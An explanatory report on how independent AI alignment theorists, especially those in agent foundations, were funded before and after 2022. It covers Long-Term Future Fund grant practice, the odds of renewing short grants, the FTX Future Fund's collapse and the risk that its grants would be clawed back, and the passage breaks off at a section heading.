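# Funding shocks and the careers of independent alignment theorists since 2022

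## Alignment theory outside institutions, and who paid for it before 2022

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals that people intend. Nobody yet knows how to specify human goals completely, or how to check that a system which behaves well in tests will continue to do so once it is more capable than its testers. Many people who work on the problem are employed by AI companies, universities or research charities, but much of the most theoretical work came from people with no employer, who lived on personal grants from a handful of linked funders. Three events since 2022 have disrupted that arrangement. The FTX Future Fund, financed by the crypto exchange FTX, collapsed in November 2022. Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety (renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025), changed what it would support. In 2024 the Machine Intelligence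 Research Institute (MIRI), the charity where the theoretical programme began, closed the team that worked on it.

### Agent foundations and the turn to abstraction

MIRI called its programme agent foundations. It was mathematical and conceptual research on what agents, goals and reasoning are, meant to make aligned AI possible. An agent here is anything that chooses actions in order to bring something about. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, argued for the programme by analogy with chess. Claude Shannon described ideal chess play in 1950 as a search through the tree of all possible moves. No computer could finish that search, but programmers now knew what their shortcuts were approximating and had some grounds for trusting them. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar account of general intelligence before anyone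 built a machine smarter than people, because they did not think testing alone could justify confidence in such a machine.

Much of the programme concerns agents that are part of the world they reason about. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares the agent in the standard mathematical picture to someone playing a video game, who sits outside the game, acts on it only through the controller, and can in principle hold all of it in mind. A real machine is smaller than its surroundings, is made of the same material, and can inspect and alter itself. This causes problems for decision theory, the study of how to choose. The usual method works out how good things would be given each possible action. But an agent that can already predict its own choice gives every other action a probability of zero, so the calculation for those actions becomes zero divided by zero. The paper also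 discusses how an agent could fit a useful model of the world into a mind smaller than that world, build a smarter successor that keeps its goals, and stop its own parts from working against each other.

John Wentworth, a former data scientist working without an employer, proposed a different approach. *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* (2019) claims that most of these problems reduce to one, abstraction, which means throwing away information about a system while keeping enough to predict some of its behaviour. An engineer, for example, can predict the pressure of a gas from a few summary figures without following any single particle. A mind smaller than its world has to do something similar with everything. By the time of *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth had developed this idea into a conjecture that different minds will converge on the same high-level concepts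 because the world's structure favours them. If that is right, a machine would probably arrive at something close to the human concept of a tree or a person without special instruction, and it would be much easier to direct it towards the things people care about.

Some researchers think this work is necessary for alignment, while others prefer to work directly on the kinds of AI that already exist, according to the *Agent foundations* entry on the Alignment Forum, the website where much of the work appears. Wentworth himself conceded in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) that the questions sound "weird pseudophilosophical" to a newcomer.

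### Why universities and companies seldom housed it

MIRI's choice of problems partly explains why its work was done outside universities and AI companies. Soares and Fallenstein confined their agenda to "uncrowded" topics that ordinary AI research might never get round to solving. They left out program verification, the mathematical checking of software, although they thought it crucial, because an active research community was already working on it. They also limited themselves to tools that would help build aligned systems rather than intelligent systems in general. Few university departments were likely to have a post in such a subject, and AI companies had little commercial reason to pay for the work, since success would not obviously make a product more capable.

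The work also lacked agreed methods. Wentworth's *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), a guide for would-be entrants, describes the field as "preparadigmatic", meaning that researchers lack both the answers and the right way to frame the questions. Wentworth compared it to optics before Newton, when, according to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, each writer had to rebuild the subject from the ground up. In *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* (2025), Alex Altair wrote that agent foundations matched neither science, where scientists look for theories that fit observations, nor mathematics, where mathematicians derive theorems from axioms that need not describe anything real. Such work fits awkwardly in a university, where referees and hiring committees judge research by the standards of an existing discipline.

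The work is also hard to publish. If it is largely a search for the right definitions, years of it may yield few results that a journal would recognise. Wentworth put most of his output on LessWrong, a discussion site closely tied to the Alignment Forum, and grantmakers read it there. In the *May 2021* (2021) grant report of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), the main source of small grants to individual alignment researchers, fund manager Adam Gleave wrote that universities and the big corporate laboratories both under-reward "distillation", the work of explaining a scattered literature clearly. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, AI safety as a whole ended up with a parallel system in which young researchers train, find money and publish their own work without passing through academia.

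Most of this is testimony from people inside that parallel system, and Wentworth was openly recruiting for it. Some theorists worked in universities. According to McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* (2023), the FTX Future Fund gave $1.5 million to Lionel Levine of Cornell University for research on alignment theory. But a university post did not reliably mean a different source of funding. McAleese was "pretty sure" that most of the academic safety groups he listed drew their money from funders in effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given sum and from which most AI safety philanthropy came.

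### What an independent researcher is

An independent researcher is someone who does research full time without an employer, usually on personal grants. Wentworth's guide uses a stricter definition, in which the researcher also decides what to work on, without a template, and has to persuade other people that the choice makes sense.

Several other arrangements resemble independent research. A fellow joins a fixed-length programme, generally with a mentor. In late 2021, for example, LTFF paid for a new summer fellowship, PIBBSS, which brought people from other disciplines into alignment for ten to twelve weeks to work on projects that the mentors selected. A contractor, like an independent researcher, has no employer, but sells a client a specified piece of work. An employee of a charity such as MIRI draws a salary, and the charity raises the money. Demski and Garrabrant wrote about embedded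 agency as MIRI researchers, while Wentworth wrote about the same problems on grants and had to explain his plans to a funder each time.

Some grantees worked independently only until they could find a job. Adam Shimi, who had a doctorate in the theory of distributed computing, received a year's funding from LTFF in 2021 for independent research. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at MIRI, mentored him informally for about an hour a week, and Shimi was looking for a job at an organisation, which the pandemic had made hard to find. Gleave counted both in his favour, since he thought it difficult to be productive alone and held long-term independent research to a fairly high standard.

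Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2022), in the *Long-Term Future Fund* report on grants of late 2021, described a six-month salary for Wentworth to do general research. The plan was so open-ended that the managers worried it might fall outside what a charitable fund may legally pay for, so they sent it to a private funder, though they meant to make similar grants through the fund in future. Hubinger, a MIRI researcher and one of those managers, had argued earlier that year that people with Wentworth's record deserved "a sort of tenure" so that they could follow ideas that others did not find exciting, but this salary covered only six months.

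### The funders and the money behind them

Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. McAleese estimated that it spent about $73 million on AI safety in 2022, most of it in large grants to organisations. MIRI was among the organisations it had supported over the years.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommends grants, which wealthy donors then pay. Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype, paid for most of them, but the fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists several under the name of another donor, Jed McCaleb. SFF's procedure favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone finds acceptable, which should suit unorthodox research. Like Open Philanthropy, SFF dealt mostly with organisations. McAleese puts its AI safety grants in 2022 at about $7 million.

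LTFF was smaller still, at about $5 million for AI safety that year, but it was the fund that individuals could realistically approach. It was part of EA Funds, a group of effective altruist grantmaking funds. It had funded Wentworth's work on abstraction almost from the start, paying for his *Abstraction 2020* series of posts and then for his first attempts to test the natural abstraction hypothesis.

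MIRI employed theorists and paid them with money it raised. The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and, by McAleese's count, had given about $20 million to AI safety projects by June. Its money came from neither Moskovitz nor Tallinn.

LTFF, then, was partly a channel for larger funders. The table follows the money one step back from the body that paid the researcher.

| Original donor | Passed through | Received by | Amount |
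|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly Dustin Moskovitz | Open Philanthropy | LTFF | $2,583,000, end of 2021 |
| Jaan Tallinn | SFF | LTFF | $675,000, by July 2021 |
| SFF's donors, mainly Tallinn | SFF | LTFF | $1,417,000, end of 2021 |
| An anonymous crypto donor | Direct gift | MIRI | $15.6 million, 2021 |
| Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum | Direct gift | MIRI | $4 million, 2021 |

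The figures for the two payments at the end of 2021 come from Bergal and colleagues, and those for the gifts to MIRI come from McAleese. *July 2021*, an earlier report from the same fund by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, records Tallinn's $675,000. *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting Support* (2022), a record from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, lists two Open Philanthropy grants in February 2022, worth $7,783,000 together, for LTFF and a sister fund. Subtracting LTFF's $2,583,000 leaves exactly $5.2 million, so the money in the table's first row is very probably one of these two grants, and adding the full sum to the table would probably count it twice.

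EA Funds stated in a 2023 organisational update that most of LTFF's funding had come from sources other than Open Philanthropy. McAleese reported that in 2022 about 40% came from Open Philanthropy and about half from direct donations. The EA Funds update also describes close ties between the two organisations. Open Philanthropy had covered the entire operating budget of EA Funds over the previous year. Asya Bergal, who chaired LTFF from February 2021, had also worked at Open Philanthropy since April 2021, and her supervisor there sat on the board of the charity that housed EA Funds. Some fund managers believed they should give Open Philanthropy's views more weight than Open Philanthropy's own evaluator thought necessary.

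The group of people who judged theoretical work was also small. When Hubinger recommended Wentworth's grant in 2021, he cited the enthusiasm of his MIRI colleagues Garrabrant and Demski, which was reasonable because they knew the subject. The funders also divided costs among themselves. In the same round, LTFF promised up to $200,000 to a new academic laboratory at Cambridge and arranged with SFF that the first $120,000 of anything SFF later gave the laboratory's head would come back to LTFF. Such cooperation kept funders from paying twice for the same thing, but it also meant that an applicant's three or four possible funders shared money, staff and referees.

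Funding for alignment research seemed plentiful in 2021 and early 2022. Hubinger wrote in a May 2021 report that he did not think AI safety was very short of funding and that a good opportunity would probably be funded. Wentworth expected to make about $90,000 that year. He told postgraduates and adjunct professors that they could probably earn more as independent alignment researchers than in their current jobs, and summed up the change as "nowadays, we have money". MIRI had so much money that it skipped its annual fundraiser, according to *Challenges with Breaking into MIRI-Style Research*, a post about how hard the field still was to enter. One commenter on the post attributed the difficulty to the research itself, saying that MIRI had tried internships and still did not know how to produce new theorists efficiently.

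In June 2022 *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* called independent research promising but noted that it still relied on "a patchwork of grants". Bergal said the LTFF's giving had grown so much in 2021 that she no longer expected small donors to be able to sustain it, and she guessed that it would depend mainly on the larger funders from then on.

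## How a career on small grants works

Independent researchers work in a repeating cycle. After some months of unpaid reading and public writing, they apply for a grant. If they get it, it funds them for as little as three months and seldom more than a year, and they apply again before the money runs out. Wentworth's *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* describes the early part of this cycle. His own terms in 2021 were good. He earned about $90,000, spent only about a day on each application, and usually had a decision in about a month.

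### Unpaid preparation and public writing

Preparing to apply takes much longer than the single day spent on the form. Wentworth left his job in late 2018, tried a few different things over the next year, and received his first grant in late 2019. He guessed that someone with a similar background who knew where they were heading could do it in a few months. One reader of the guide, who had enough money to keep working for about three years, asked whether eight weeks of trial research would be enough before applying. Wentworth thought twelve to sixteen weeks more realistic, because a beginner needs much of that time to make an unfamiliar approach understandable to other people.

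Newcomers prepare partly by reading, mainly to learn which strategies have already failed and to pick up enough jargon to be understood. Wentworth then told them to ask themselves two questions that the mathematician Richard Hamming used to ask his colleagues at Bell Labs: What are the most important problems in your field, and how are you going to solve them? He thought most weak applications came from people who had no idea how their project would help with alignment. He guessed that a large majority of applicants with clear answers to both questions got funded.

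The answers also had to reach the people with the money. Oliver Habryka, one of LTFF's managers, had told Wentworth that a successful applicant usually did one of three things:

- wrote an application that showed a real grasp of the alignment problem and a serious strategy, which was rare;
- had a reference from someone the managers knew and trusted;
- had public writing, typically posts on LessWrong, that showed the same grasp and strategy.

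Newcomers mostly had to rely on the third. Wentworth advised them to publish their strategy and the intuitions behind it, with plenty of examples, and to ask experienced researchers directly for comments, since those researchers ignored most of what appeared on the site. Applicants who had done this had little left to explain on the form, which Habryka wished they would write as if emailing him about their plans. When RGRGRG, who had left a job at a large technology company to try alignment research, asked on LessWrong how to get funding, an independent researcher gave advice much like Wentworth's, suggesting that he show the plan to other researchers who could check it.

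References mattered most when the work was hardest to understand. Vanessa Kosoy is trying to build a mathematical theory of learning agents and how to align them. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020) report, Habryka recommended $100,000 for her although he did not fully understand her agenda. He relied on strong references from MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and a few independent researchers. When he recommended another $100,000 in 2023, he still had not found anyone who could explain the work to him fairly simply. A theorist in that position depends on a handful of readers staying in the field and being willing to vouch for her.

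Steven Byrnes, a physicist in Boston, took a slower and safer route than Wentworth. He began alignment as a hobby around March 2019, hoping at most to write useful comments on other people's posts. He wrote an introductory talk, published some original ideas that turned out to be bad, then blogged about different ones for roughly a year. He could not join an organisation because he did not want to move to another city, and he applied to LTFF. LTFF rejected him and told him exactly what he was missing, but with a job and children he had little time to act on the advice. Meanwhile his application went round to other people, and a few months later Beth Barnes, an alignment researcher, offered to fund him for a year of full-time work, an offer he described as coming "out of the blue". Her money came from a donor lottery at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), in which donors pool their gifts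 and a random draw decides which of them directs the whole pool.

LTFF sometimes passed applications to other funders, with the applicant's permission, but it had no system for this. Byrnes's second chance therefore depended on the right person seeing his application. He and Wentworth also both succeeded after their preparation. People who spent a year preparing and then gave up had less reason to write about it, so these two accounts are good evidence of how the route works but poor evidence of how often it succeeds.

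### The application and the decision

LTFF originally held three application rounds a year. In the report on their July 2021 grants, Bergal and colleagues announced that people could now apply at any time, a useful change for anyone whose money might run out between rounds. The fund's managers worked part-time, typically three to ten hours a week. They scored each application from −5 to +5, where zero meant no impact, and Gleave wrote in 2020 that the threshold for funding was 2.5. LTFF reported that when Wentworth applied in 2021 for money to test the natural abstraction hypothesis, four of the six managers gave him the highest possible score. By 2023 a single manager looked into most applications, with the chair as a second reader.

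Grantmakers tolerated unorthodox work. Wentworth and Hubinger once compared how they would judge applications. They disagreed about what mattered most in alignment and expected to rank applicants differently, but thought they would mostly agree on who deserved any money at all. Wentworth attributed this to the abundance of money, which let a manager fund a project he thought was probably mistaken, so long as there was some plausible view on which it would be valuable. Habryka did this repeatedly for Alexander Turner, who was studying when AI systems seek power and how training shapes their goals. Habryka strongly disagreed with Turner's research directions but still considered the grants to him among the best LTFF had made in recent years, because Turner kept producing more insight than Habryka had expected.

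When money became scarcer, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) raised its standard for grants. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a report on the fund's grants from January 2022 onwards, dates the change to the end of 2022. If the managers' scores were consistent over time, 28% of the grants made earlier that year would have failed the new standard.

LTFF had grown a great deal by then. In 2020 it received 211 applications and made 34 grants, worth about $1.3 million. Between March 2022 and March 2023 it received 878 applications and made 263 grants, worth about $9.1 million. It went from making about one grant for every six applications to three for every ten, while the average grant fell from roughly $38,000 to $35,000.

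Bergal and colleagues reported that the fund accepted 50.0% of applications in the sixteen months to April 2023, or 37.4% counting "desk rejections", the applications that managers turned down without a full evaluation. The median response took 29 days, close to Wentworth's estimate of a month, but some applicants waited far longer, and the mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days. For the following eleven months, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues reported acceptance rates of only 23.7% without desk rejections and 19.3% with them.

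Little of the money went to the kind of theory that MIRI and Wentworth worked on. The April 2023 report covers 327 grants, and the public summaries of seven mention agent foundations, agency or natural abstraction. Those seven grants total about $339,000, a little under 3% of the $12.16 million paid out. The largest, $180,000, went to Wentworth, and the other six averaged about $26,000. They included three months of agent foundations research, support for a doctorate on embedded agency, and $6,000 for someone in Buenos Aires who wanted to study full time and start a local group.

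A broader count includes Kosoy's grant and one to a student of infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning under uncertainty that belongs to Kosoy's programme. It also includes Alex Altair's work on optimisation, Alfred Harwood's on decision theory, and a project on Wentworth's question about what kinds of agents selection tends to produce. That makes twelve grants and about $489,000, or 4%. Both counts may be too low, since 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked that their grants not be reported publicly. Even if a few of them were theorists, the field was a small part of the fund's work, though it had relied heavily on the fund.

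LTFF's managers closed it in August 2026, and EA Funds opened a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which started with about $1 million and also accepts applications from individuals. According to *Closing the LTFF*, grants to individuals were among the legally complex grants that took a disproportionate amount of the managers' time, which helps explain why so few funders offered them.

### What the money covers

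LTFF had a rule of thumb for pay, especially for people without a track record. A manager estimated what the applicant would earn for similar work in industry, in the place where they planned to live, and took 70% of it. The manager considered changing the applicant's request only if it was not close to that figure, and was readier to cut a high request than to raise a low one. LTFF wanted to pay people enough that they would not go to industry instead, without attracting those who wanted a comfortable salary and little supervision.

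Grant money is worth less than the same amount in salary, though. Habryka thought self-employed people should get about 20 to 40% more than employees, to cover health insurance, payroll taxes and the administration that an employer usually handles. For example, someone who could earn $150,000 in industry would get a grant of $105,000 under the rule. If the manager adds nothing for self-employment, that is equivalent to a salary of $75,000 to $87,500, or roughly 50 to 58% of the industry figure. By the same calculation, Wentworth's $90,000 was worth a salary of about $64,000 to $75,000.

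In an appendix to the April 2023 report, Caleb Parikh of EA Funds acknowledged that grantees went without health insurance, office space and operations support, and often had less financial security than employees. A grantee who falls ill also gets no sick pay, and the grant's end date doesn't move unless the funder agrees. No employer deducts tax or pension contributions, so grantees have to work out what they owe and set aside enough to pay it. The most important omission from Parikh's list is the next year's income. A funder can end its support by declining the next application, without the notice an employer would have to give.

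Some researchers found partial substitutes. Participants in *Long Term Future Fund ask us anything*, a public question session in December 2020, mentioned the Ronin Institute in the United States and IGDORE, which could receive money from some European funders. Such institutes administer grants for people outside universities and can formally employ them, which may give them access to health cover or welfare benefits. But the institutes keep part of each grant to cover their costs. One participant calculated that, for a project in the United States, it was cheaper to buy insurance and pay self-employment tax directly, although joining an institute would have saved a lot of trouble.

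A grant can also turn out to be too small. Adam Shimi ran short of money before his one-year grant of $60,000 was over, and received a top-up of $17,355 so that he could work more productively (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *December 2021*, 2021). He was fortunate that the grant managers still liked his research, because an independent researcher who runs short has no employer to ask for an advance.

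### Getting the next grant

At the December 2020 session, one questioner said LTFF seemed to have made few second or third grants to the same individuals, and asked what people did when their money ran out. Gleave replied that he expected most grants not to be renewals. Many paid for a career change or a single project, so the small number of renewals does not show that LTFF was refusing many renewal applications. But he also said that LTFF tended to hold renewals to a higher standard. It deliberately took chances on people a cautious employer would not hire, and it did not want to keep funding those whose work had clearly failed. Every grantee had to submit a progress report, and when a grantee applied for renewal, LTFF evaluated in detail what the earlier grant had achieved.

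Habryka shared the questioner's worry and said the process had "a lot of unnecessary uncertainty and risk in it". He saw LTFF as something like a venture capital fund, which would back projects early and leave the more established ones to other funders. That could work for a new charity, which might grow until it suited Open Philanthropy or SFF, but it helped a lone theorist much less, because they would still be one person after five successful years.

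In 2021 the fund manager Daniel Eth supported a third grant, of $80,401, for Tegan McCaslin, an independent researcher on AI forecasting. He based his decision on her work under the first two grants, which compared the brains of birds and primates and the efficiency of evolution and machine learning. He also listed the risks of working alone for years: the research can drift away from what the field needs, the researcher can get too little criticism to improve, and good results can go unread because no organisation circulates them. Eth thought McCaslin had avoided the first risk but suspected that the third was already affecting her, and he suggested she publish more of her work before it was finished.

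Wentworth did better than almost anyone. The fund's reports record these grants:

| When | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | $30,000 | A theory of abstraction for embedded agency |
| April 2021 | $35,000 | Tools to test the natural abstraction hypothesis |
| Second half of 2021 | $50,000 | Six months of general research, from a private funder |
| September 2022 | $180,000 | One year of research on applications of natural abstraction |

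Wentworth's first listed grant came from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) in 2019. His two grants in 2021 totaled $85,000, close to the $90,000 he expected to make that year, so his good income probably depended on two separate funding decisions. By the end of 2021, another person's income also depended on his reputation. LTFF gave Aysajan Eziz $45,000 for a nine-month apprenticeship with him. Habryka, who knew little about Eziz, made the grant because he wanted more people to work with Wentworth.

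### The odds of lasting five years

Foundational research can take many years, so the calculation below shows how relying on a series of short grants affects someone's chances of finishing it. The probabilities are illustrative. LTFF's published acceptance rates combine first applications with renewals. Renewals could be accepted more or less often than first applications, because someone seeking a renewal has already been approved once but faces a higher standard.

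Suppose a researcher with a one-year grant wants to work for five years. They need four one-year renewals. If each succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of getting all four is *p*⁴.

| Source of renewals | Chance each year | Chance of five funded years |
|---|---|---|
| One funder, fairly reliable | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| One funder, even odds | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Two independent funders, even odds at each | 0.75 | 0.32 |
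| Two funders with one donor, even odds at each | 0.58 | 0.12 |

A researcher on one-year grants, each with a 0.8 chance of renewal, is more likely than not to lose funding within five years. With six-month grants, the same five years require nine renewals, and the chance of getting all of them at 0.8 each is only 0.13.

Savings can greatly improve a researcher's chance of getting through the five years. With enough to survive one refusal and apply again with the same odds, the chance is *p*⁴ + 4*p*⁴(1 − *p*), because the refusal can come before any of the four successes. This raises the chance from 0.41 to 0.74 when *p* is 0.8, and from 0.06 to 0.19 when *p* is 0.5. A person with family money or a well-paid previous career therefore has much better prospects than an equally good theorist who lives from grant to grant.

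A second funder improves the chance of renewal every year if its money comes from a separate source. If two independent funders each approve a renewal half the time, at least one approves with probability 0.75. The benefit is smaller if they share a donor, as in the table's last row, and disappears if they always make the same decision. Suppose the shared donor provides enough money in six years out of ten, and in those years each funder independently approves the renewal with probability 5/6. Each funder still approves half the time overall, since 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5. But both refuse in the other four years, so the chance of at least one approval is 0.6 × (1 − (1/6)²), or about 0.58.

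Alignment theorists had fewer independent sources of funding than a list of funders would suggest, because their possible funders shared donors and referees. An applicant who failed to convince one funder might well fare no better with another, however much money both had. Kosoy's 2023 grant spread the risk by splitting her stipend between two funders. LTFF paid half for two years and MIRI paid the other half, so losing one of them would only have halved her income.

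The FTX Future Fund had its own source of money, so it gave applicants more of a separate second chance. But even a funder with its own money is not fully independent of other funders, because if it fails, its grantees apply to the others.

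## The collapse of the FTX Future Fund and its effect on individual grantees

The FTX Future Fund, financed mostly by FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, operated for less than nine months. It aimed to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year (Howcroft, 2023, *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, Reuters). Even the lower figure was about twenty times what LTFF spent on AI safety in 2022, though the Future Fund also paid for work on pandemics, forecasting and several other causes. It also sought out individuals to fund, which was unusual for a funder of that size.

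### How the fund found people

The FTX Future Fund's main method was regranting, in which a funder gives individuals a budget to award grants on its behalf. It initially invited 21 regrantors because it believed that large funders often do not hear about the best opportunities (FTX Future Fund, 2022). It wanted people whose ideas its own staff would miss, and leaned towards those who did not already have easy access to money. It was also reluctant to fund organisations that effective altruist funders already supported, which left more room for newcomers and people working alone.

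Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) reported in *Future Fund June 2022 Update* that the programme had more than 100 regrantors by early April. Their budgets ran from $100,000 to a few million dollars, with more near the lower end. A regrantor who found a promising researcher sent the fund a recommendation. Staff checked it for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the wider community, and approved it unless they found a problem. They typically answered within 72 hours, compared with about a month at LTFF.

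The Future Fund approved one grant within 24 hours. A regrantor had read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley, and offered to pay him to work on biosecurity. Leach had to respond soon to a law firm's job offer, and the quick approval let him turn it down. Beckstead and colleagues described this as a success, which it was at the time. It also shows how readily someone could give up a conventional career to rely on a funder only a few months old.

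The fund did not publish the regrantors' names, so a researcher could not simply write to one. Defenders of this policy expected applicants to swamp or flatter anyone known to have a budget, and to keep asking until they found a regrantor careless enough to say yes. Others worried about favouritism and about rewarding people for socialising in the right circles in the San Francisco Bay Area. Anyone without such contacts had to use an open call, which lasted three weeks and attracted more than 1,700 applications. The fund accepted 69 of them, about 4%, although it accepted proposals that closely matched its priorities at a much higher rate. It had no plans to hold another open call soon.

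### Many grants and little money

By June 2022 the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Of these, 76 , worth about $20 million, were for AI, and regrantors had made 60 of them. The table breaks down the whole portfolio by size.

| Size of grant or investment | Number | Total value | Number made by regrantors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 119 | $2 million | 110 |
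| $50,000 to $500,000 | 102 | $20 million | 47 |
| $500,000 or more | 41 | $109 million | 11 |

Grants under $50,000 made up 45% of grants by number but about 1.5% of the money, and averaged roughly $17,000. Beckstead and colleagues did not report the sizes of AI grants separately, but many of their examples of small grants were for AI work. Thomas Kwa received $37,500 for AI safety research, and Andi Peng received $42,600 for salary and computing to work on AI alignment. More than 20 university students received between $3,000 and $20,000 each for summer research and study, mainly in AI safety.

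The fund's failure hurt many people who had received very little of its money. Another funder could have replaced all 119 small grants for about $2 million, less than half of what LTFF gave to AI safety that year. Finding the time to reassess the applicants would probably have been harder than finding the money, because regranting had spread that work over more than 100 people, while LTFF had a handful of part-time managers.

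For many small grantees, the next grant may have mattered more than the one they already had. The fund paid regrantors partly according to whether its own staff later approved support for projects the regrantors had started. A $15,000 grant was therefore often a trial that could lead to a larger one. The regranting experiment was due to end around the start of October, and in June the team guessed that it should continue in some form.

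### November 2022

In early November the news site CoinDesk reported that Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, held too much of its wealth in FTT, a token issued by FTX. FTX was soon short of cash. The five members of the Future Fund's team resigned on Thursday 10 November. *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022), published early the next morning, gives this date, as does a bibliographic record of the team's letter, *The FTX Future Fund Team Has Resigned* (2022). Howcroft dates the resignation to 11 November, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, perhaps because it was already Friday in London when the letter appeared.

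In the letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues told grantees that they could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably fail to honour many of its commitments. They no longer worked for the fund, but they set up an email address and offered to answer questions in a personal capacity. The fund never published a list of the grants it had promised but not paid, so the total loss to those grantees is unknown.

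The best-documented case is Korbinian Kettnaker's. He had just begun a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge, and the fund had awarded him $158,000 to cover fees of about £27,000 a year and a yearly stipend of £18,000. The money had not arrived by November, but Kettnaker expected it before his first bill at the end of term. He told Howcroft that when he saw the news about FTX, he did not at first connect it with himself. His college gave him until 31 January to find other funding. He found none, asked the university to hold his place for the rest of the academic year, and left on 1 February.

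Open Philanthropy had no money invested in FTX, but it expected many of the Future Fund's grantees to apply to it for money. Within days it paused most new commitments on AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community. It expected the pause to last about a month and thought it would still fund many of those left waiting within three months. During the pause it would honour existing commitments and consider urgent requests that were very likely to succeed, especially small ones. Its own capital had also fallen with the stock market, and it said it would have to accept a smaller share of proposals even after the pause.

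Some people disagreed with this response. One commenter urged Open Philanthropy to spend considerably more over the following year. Another accepted that the standard had to rise somewhat, but argued that each extra dollar should now do unusually large amounts of good because there was much less money for the same people and projects. He suggested asking the fund's former team which of their grants they were most enthusiastic about, so that others could use their judgements. A more sceptical reader replied that a project did not deserve rescue merely because FTX had chosen it, and proposed three-month exit grants to help people move on. Three months' pay would have supported an independent researcher through an application to LTFF and the usual wait for an answer, with some time left to look for a job.

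The emergency offers were much smaller than that. Nonlinear, a small organisation in effective altruism, invited applications from Future Fund grantees who would benefit substantially from less than $10,000, using a form that took under ten minutes. A separate round of AI safety microgrants offered up to $2,000 a person from a total of $6,000. People also shared details of a doctoral fellowship with a deadline of 15 November and a $20 million programme at the US National Science Foundation. The programme was of little use to theorists who needed money in December, because it mostly funded work on monitoring and robustness and its first deadline was in May 2023.

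Even if grantees had received all their money, a six-month or one-year grant from the spring or summer of 2022 would have run out between that autumn and the summer of 2023. Many therefore needed a renewal just as Open Philanthropy was pausing and LTFF was raising its standard. LTFF had also received about $750,000 of FTX's money through Effective Ventures, the charity that housed it.

### Whether grantees could keep the money

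After a bankruptcy, an estate gathers whatever the failed company still has and shares it among the people the company owes. It can also demand back money that the company paid out before it failed, which lawyers call a clawback. The recipient need not have done anything wrong. Under US law, FTX's estate could make two main kinds of claim:

- A preference claim covers payments in the 90 days before the bankruptcy filing, which for FTX meant from about the middle of August 2022. The idea is to stop a failing company from favouring some recipients at the expense of everyone else it owes.
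- A fraudulent conveyance claim can reach back two years before the filing, and so covered everything the Future Fund ever paid. The estate has to argue that the company moved money out of its creditors' reach. Such claims are harder to prove and less common, and lawyers tend to reserve them for large or irregular payments.

The estate also had a deadline. It had to bring its claims within two years of the filing, which meant by November 2024.

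The fund's payment arrangements made grantees' legal position harder to work out. Some grants came from companies in the bankruptcy, such as Alameda, while others came from FTX Foundation Inc., a charity that was not among the 134 entities in the filing. Some grantees hoped that being paid by the charity protected them. But the law lets a bankruptcy estate recover money from later recipients as well as the first, unless a later recipient took it in good faith and gave something of value in return. A supplier who sold a grantee a computer would almost certainly be safe, but a researcher who had spent the grant writing about alignment was less certain to be, because the research produced nothing that could be distributed to FTX's customers.

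Lawyers appeared to disagree about how likely clawbacks were. Open Philanthropy's managing counsel warned grantees that the estate would probably ask for money paid within the 90 days before the bankruptcy filing, while another person had heard from lawyers that preference claims were very unlikely to apply to Future Fund grantees. Both could have been right, because a letter demanding repayment costs almost nothing to send, but a lawsuit over a $17,000 grant could easily cost more than it recovered. When the estate later settled with Effective Ventures, the estate's lawyers told the court that it would have been uneconomical to sue the many smaller recipients to whom the charity had passed on money.

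In the winter of 2022, grantees had to decide whether to spend their grants without knowing whether they would have to return the money. In February 2023 FTX asked people who had received payments from the bankrupt companies to return them by the end of the month, and threatened legal action against those who did not. The announcement did not mention the Future Fund. About a dozen grantees, with grants of between $100,000 and $2 million, had contacted Mark Felger, a bankruptcy lawyer. He told Howcroft that none of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand, and many of them planned to wait. Felger could not tell how hard the estate would pursue smaller sums.

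The uncertainty could use up a researcher's runway (how long they can keep working on the money in hand) even if the estate never made a claim. Suppose someone received $36,000 in early September 2022 for six months of research and spent $6,000 a month. By mid-November they had about $21,000 left. That would cover another three and a half months of work if it was safe to spend, but if they set it aside in case the estate asked for it, they had to stop immediately. A demand for the whole grant would still have left them $15,000 short. The managing counsel's husband had a Future Fund grant, which he had received more than 90 days before the filing. The couple decided not to commit any more of it for the time being, although she said this made very little difference to their finances.

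The estate's deadline for suing grantees passed in November 2024, and the estate does not appear to have extended it. After that, a grantee was safe under US law unless the estate had already filed a complaint against them or they had signed an agreement to pause the deadline. A demand letter alone did not preserve the estate's claim. Grantees in other countries could be slightly less certain. One in New Zealand pointed out that the limit there was six years, though he doubted that anyone would hire lawyers there over a grant as small as his.

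### Organisations and people on their own

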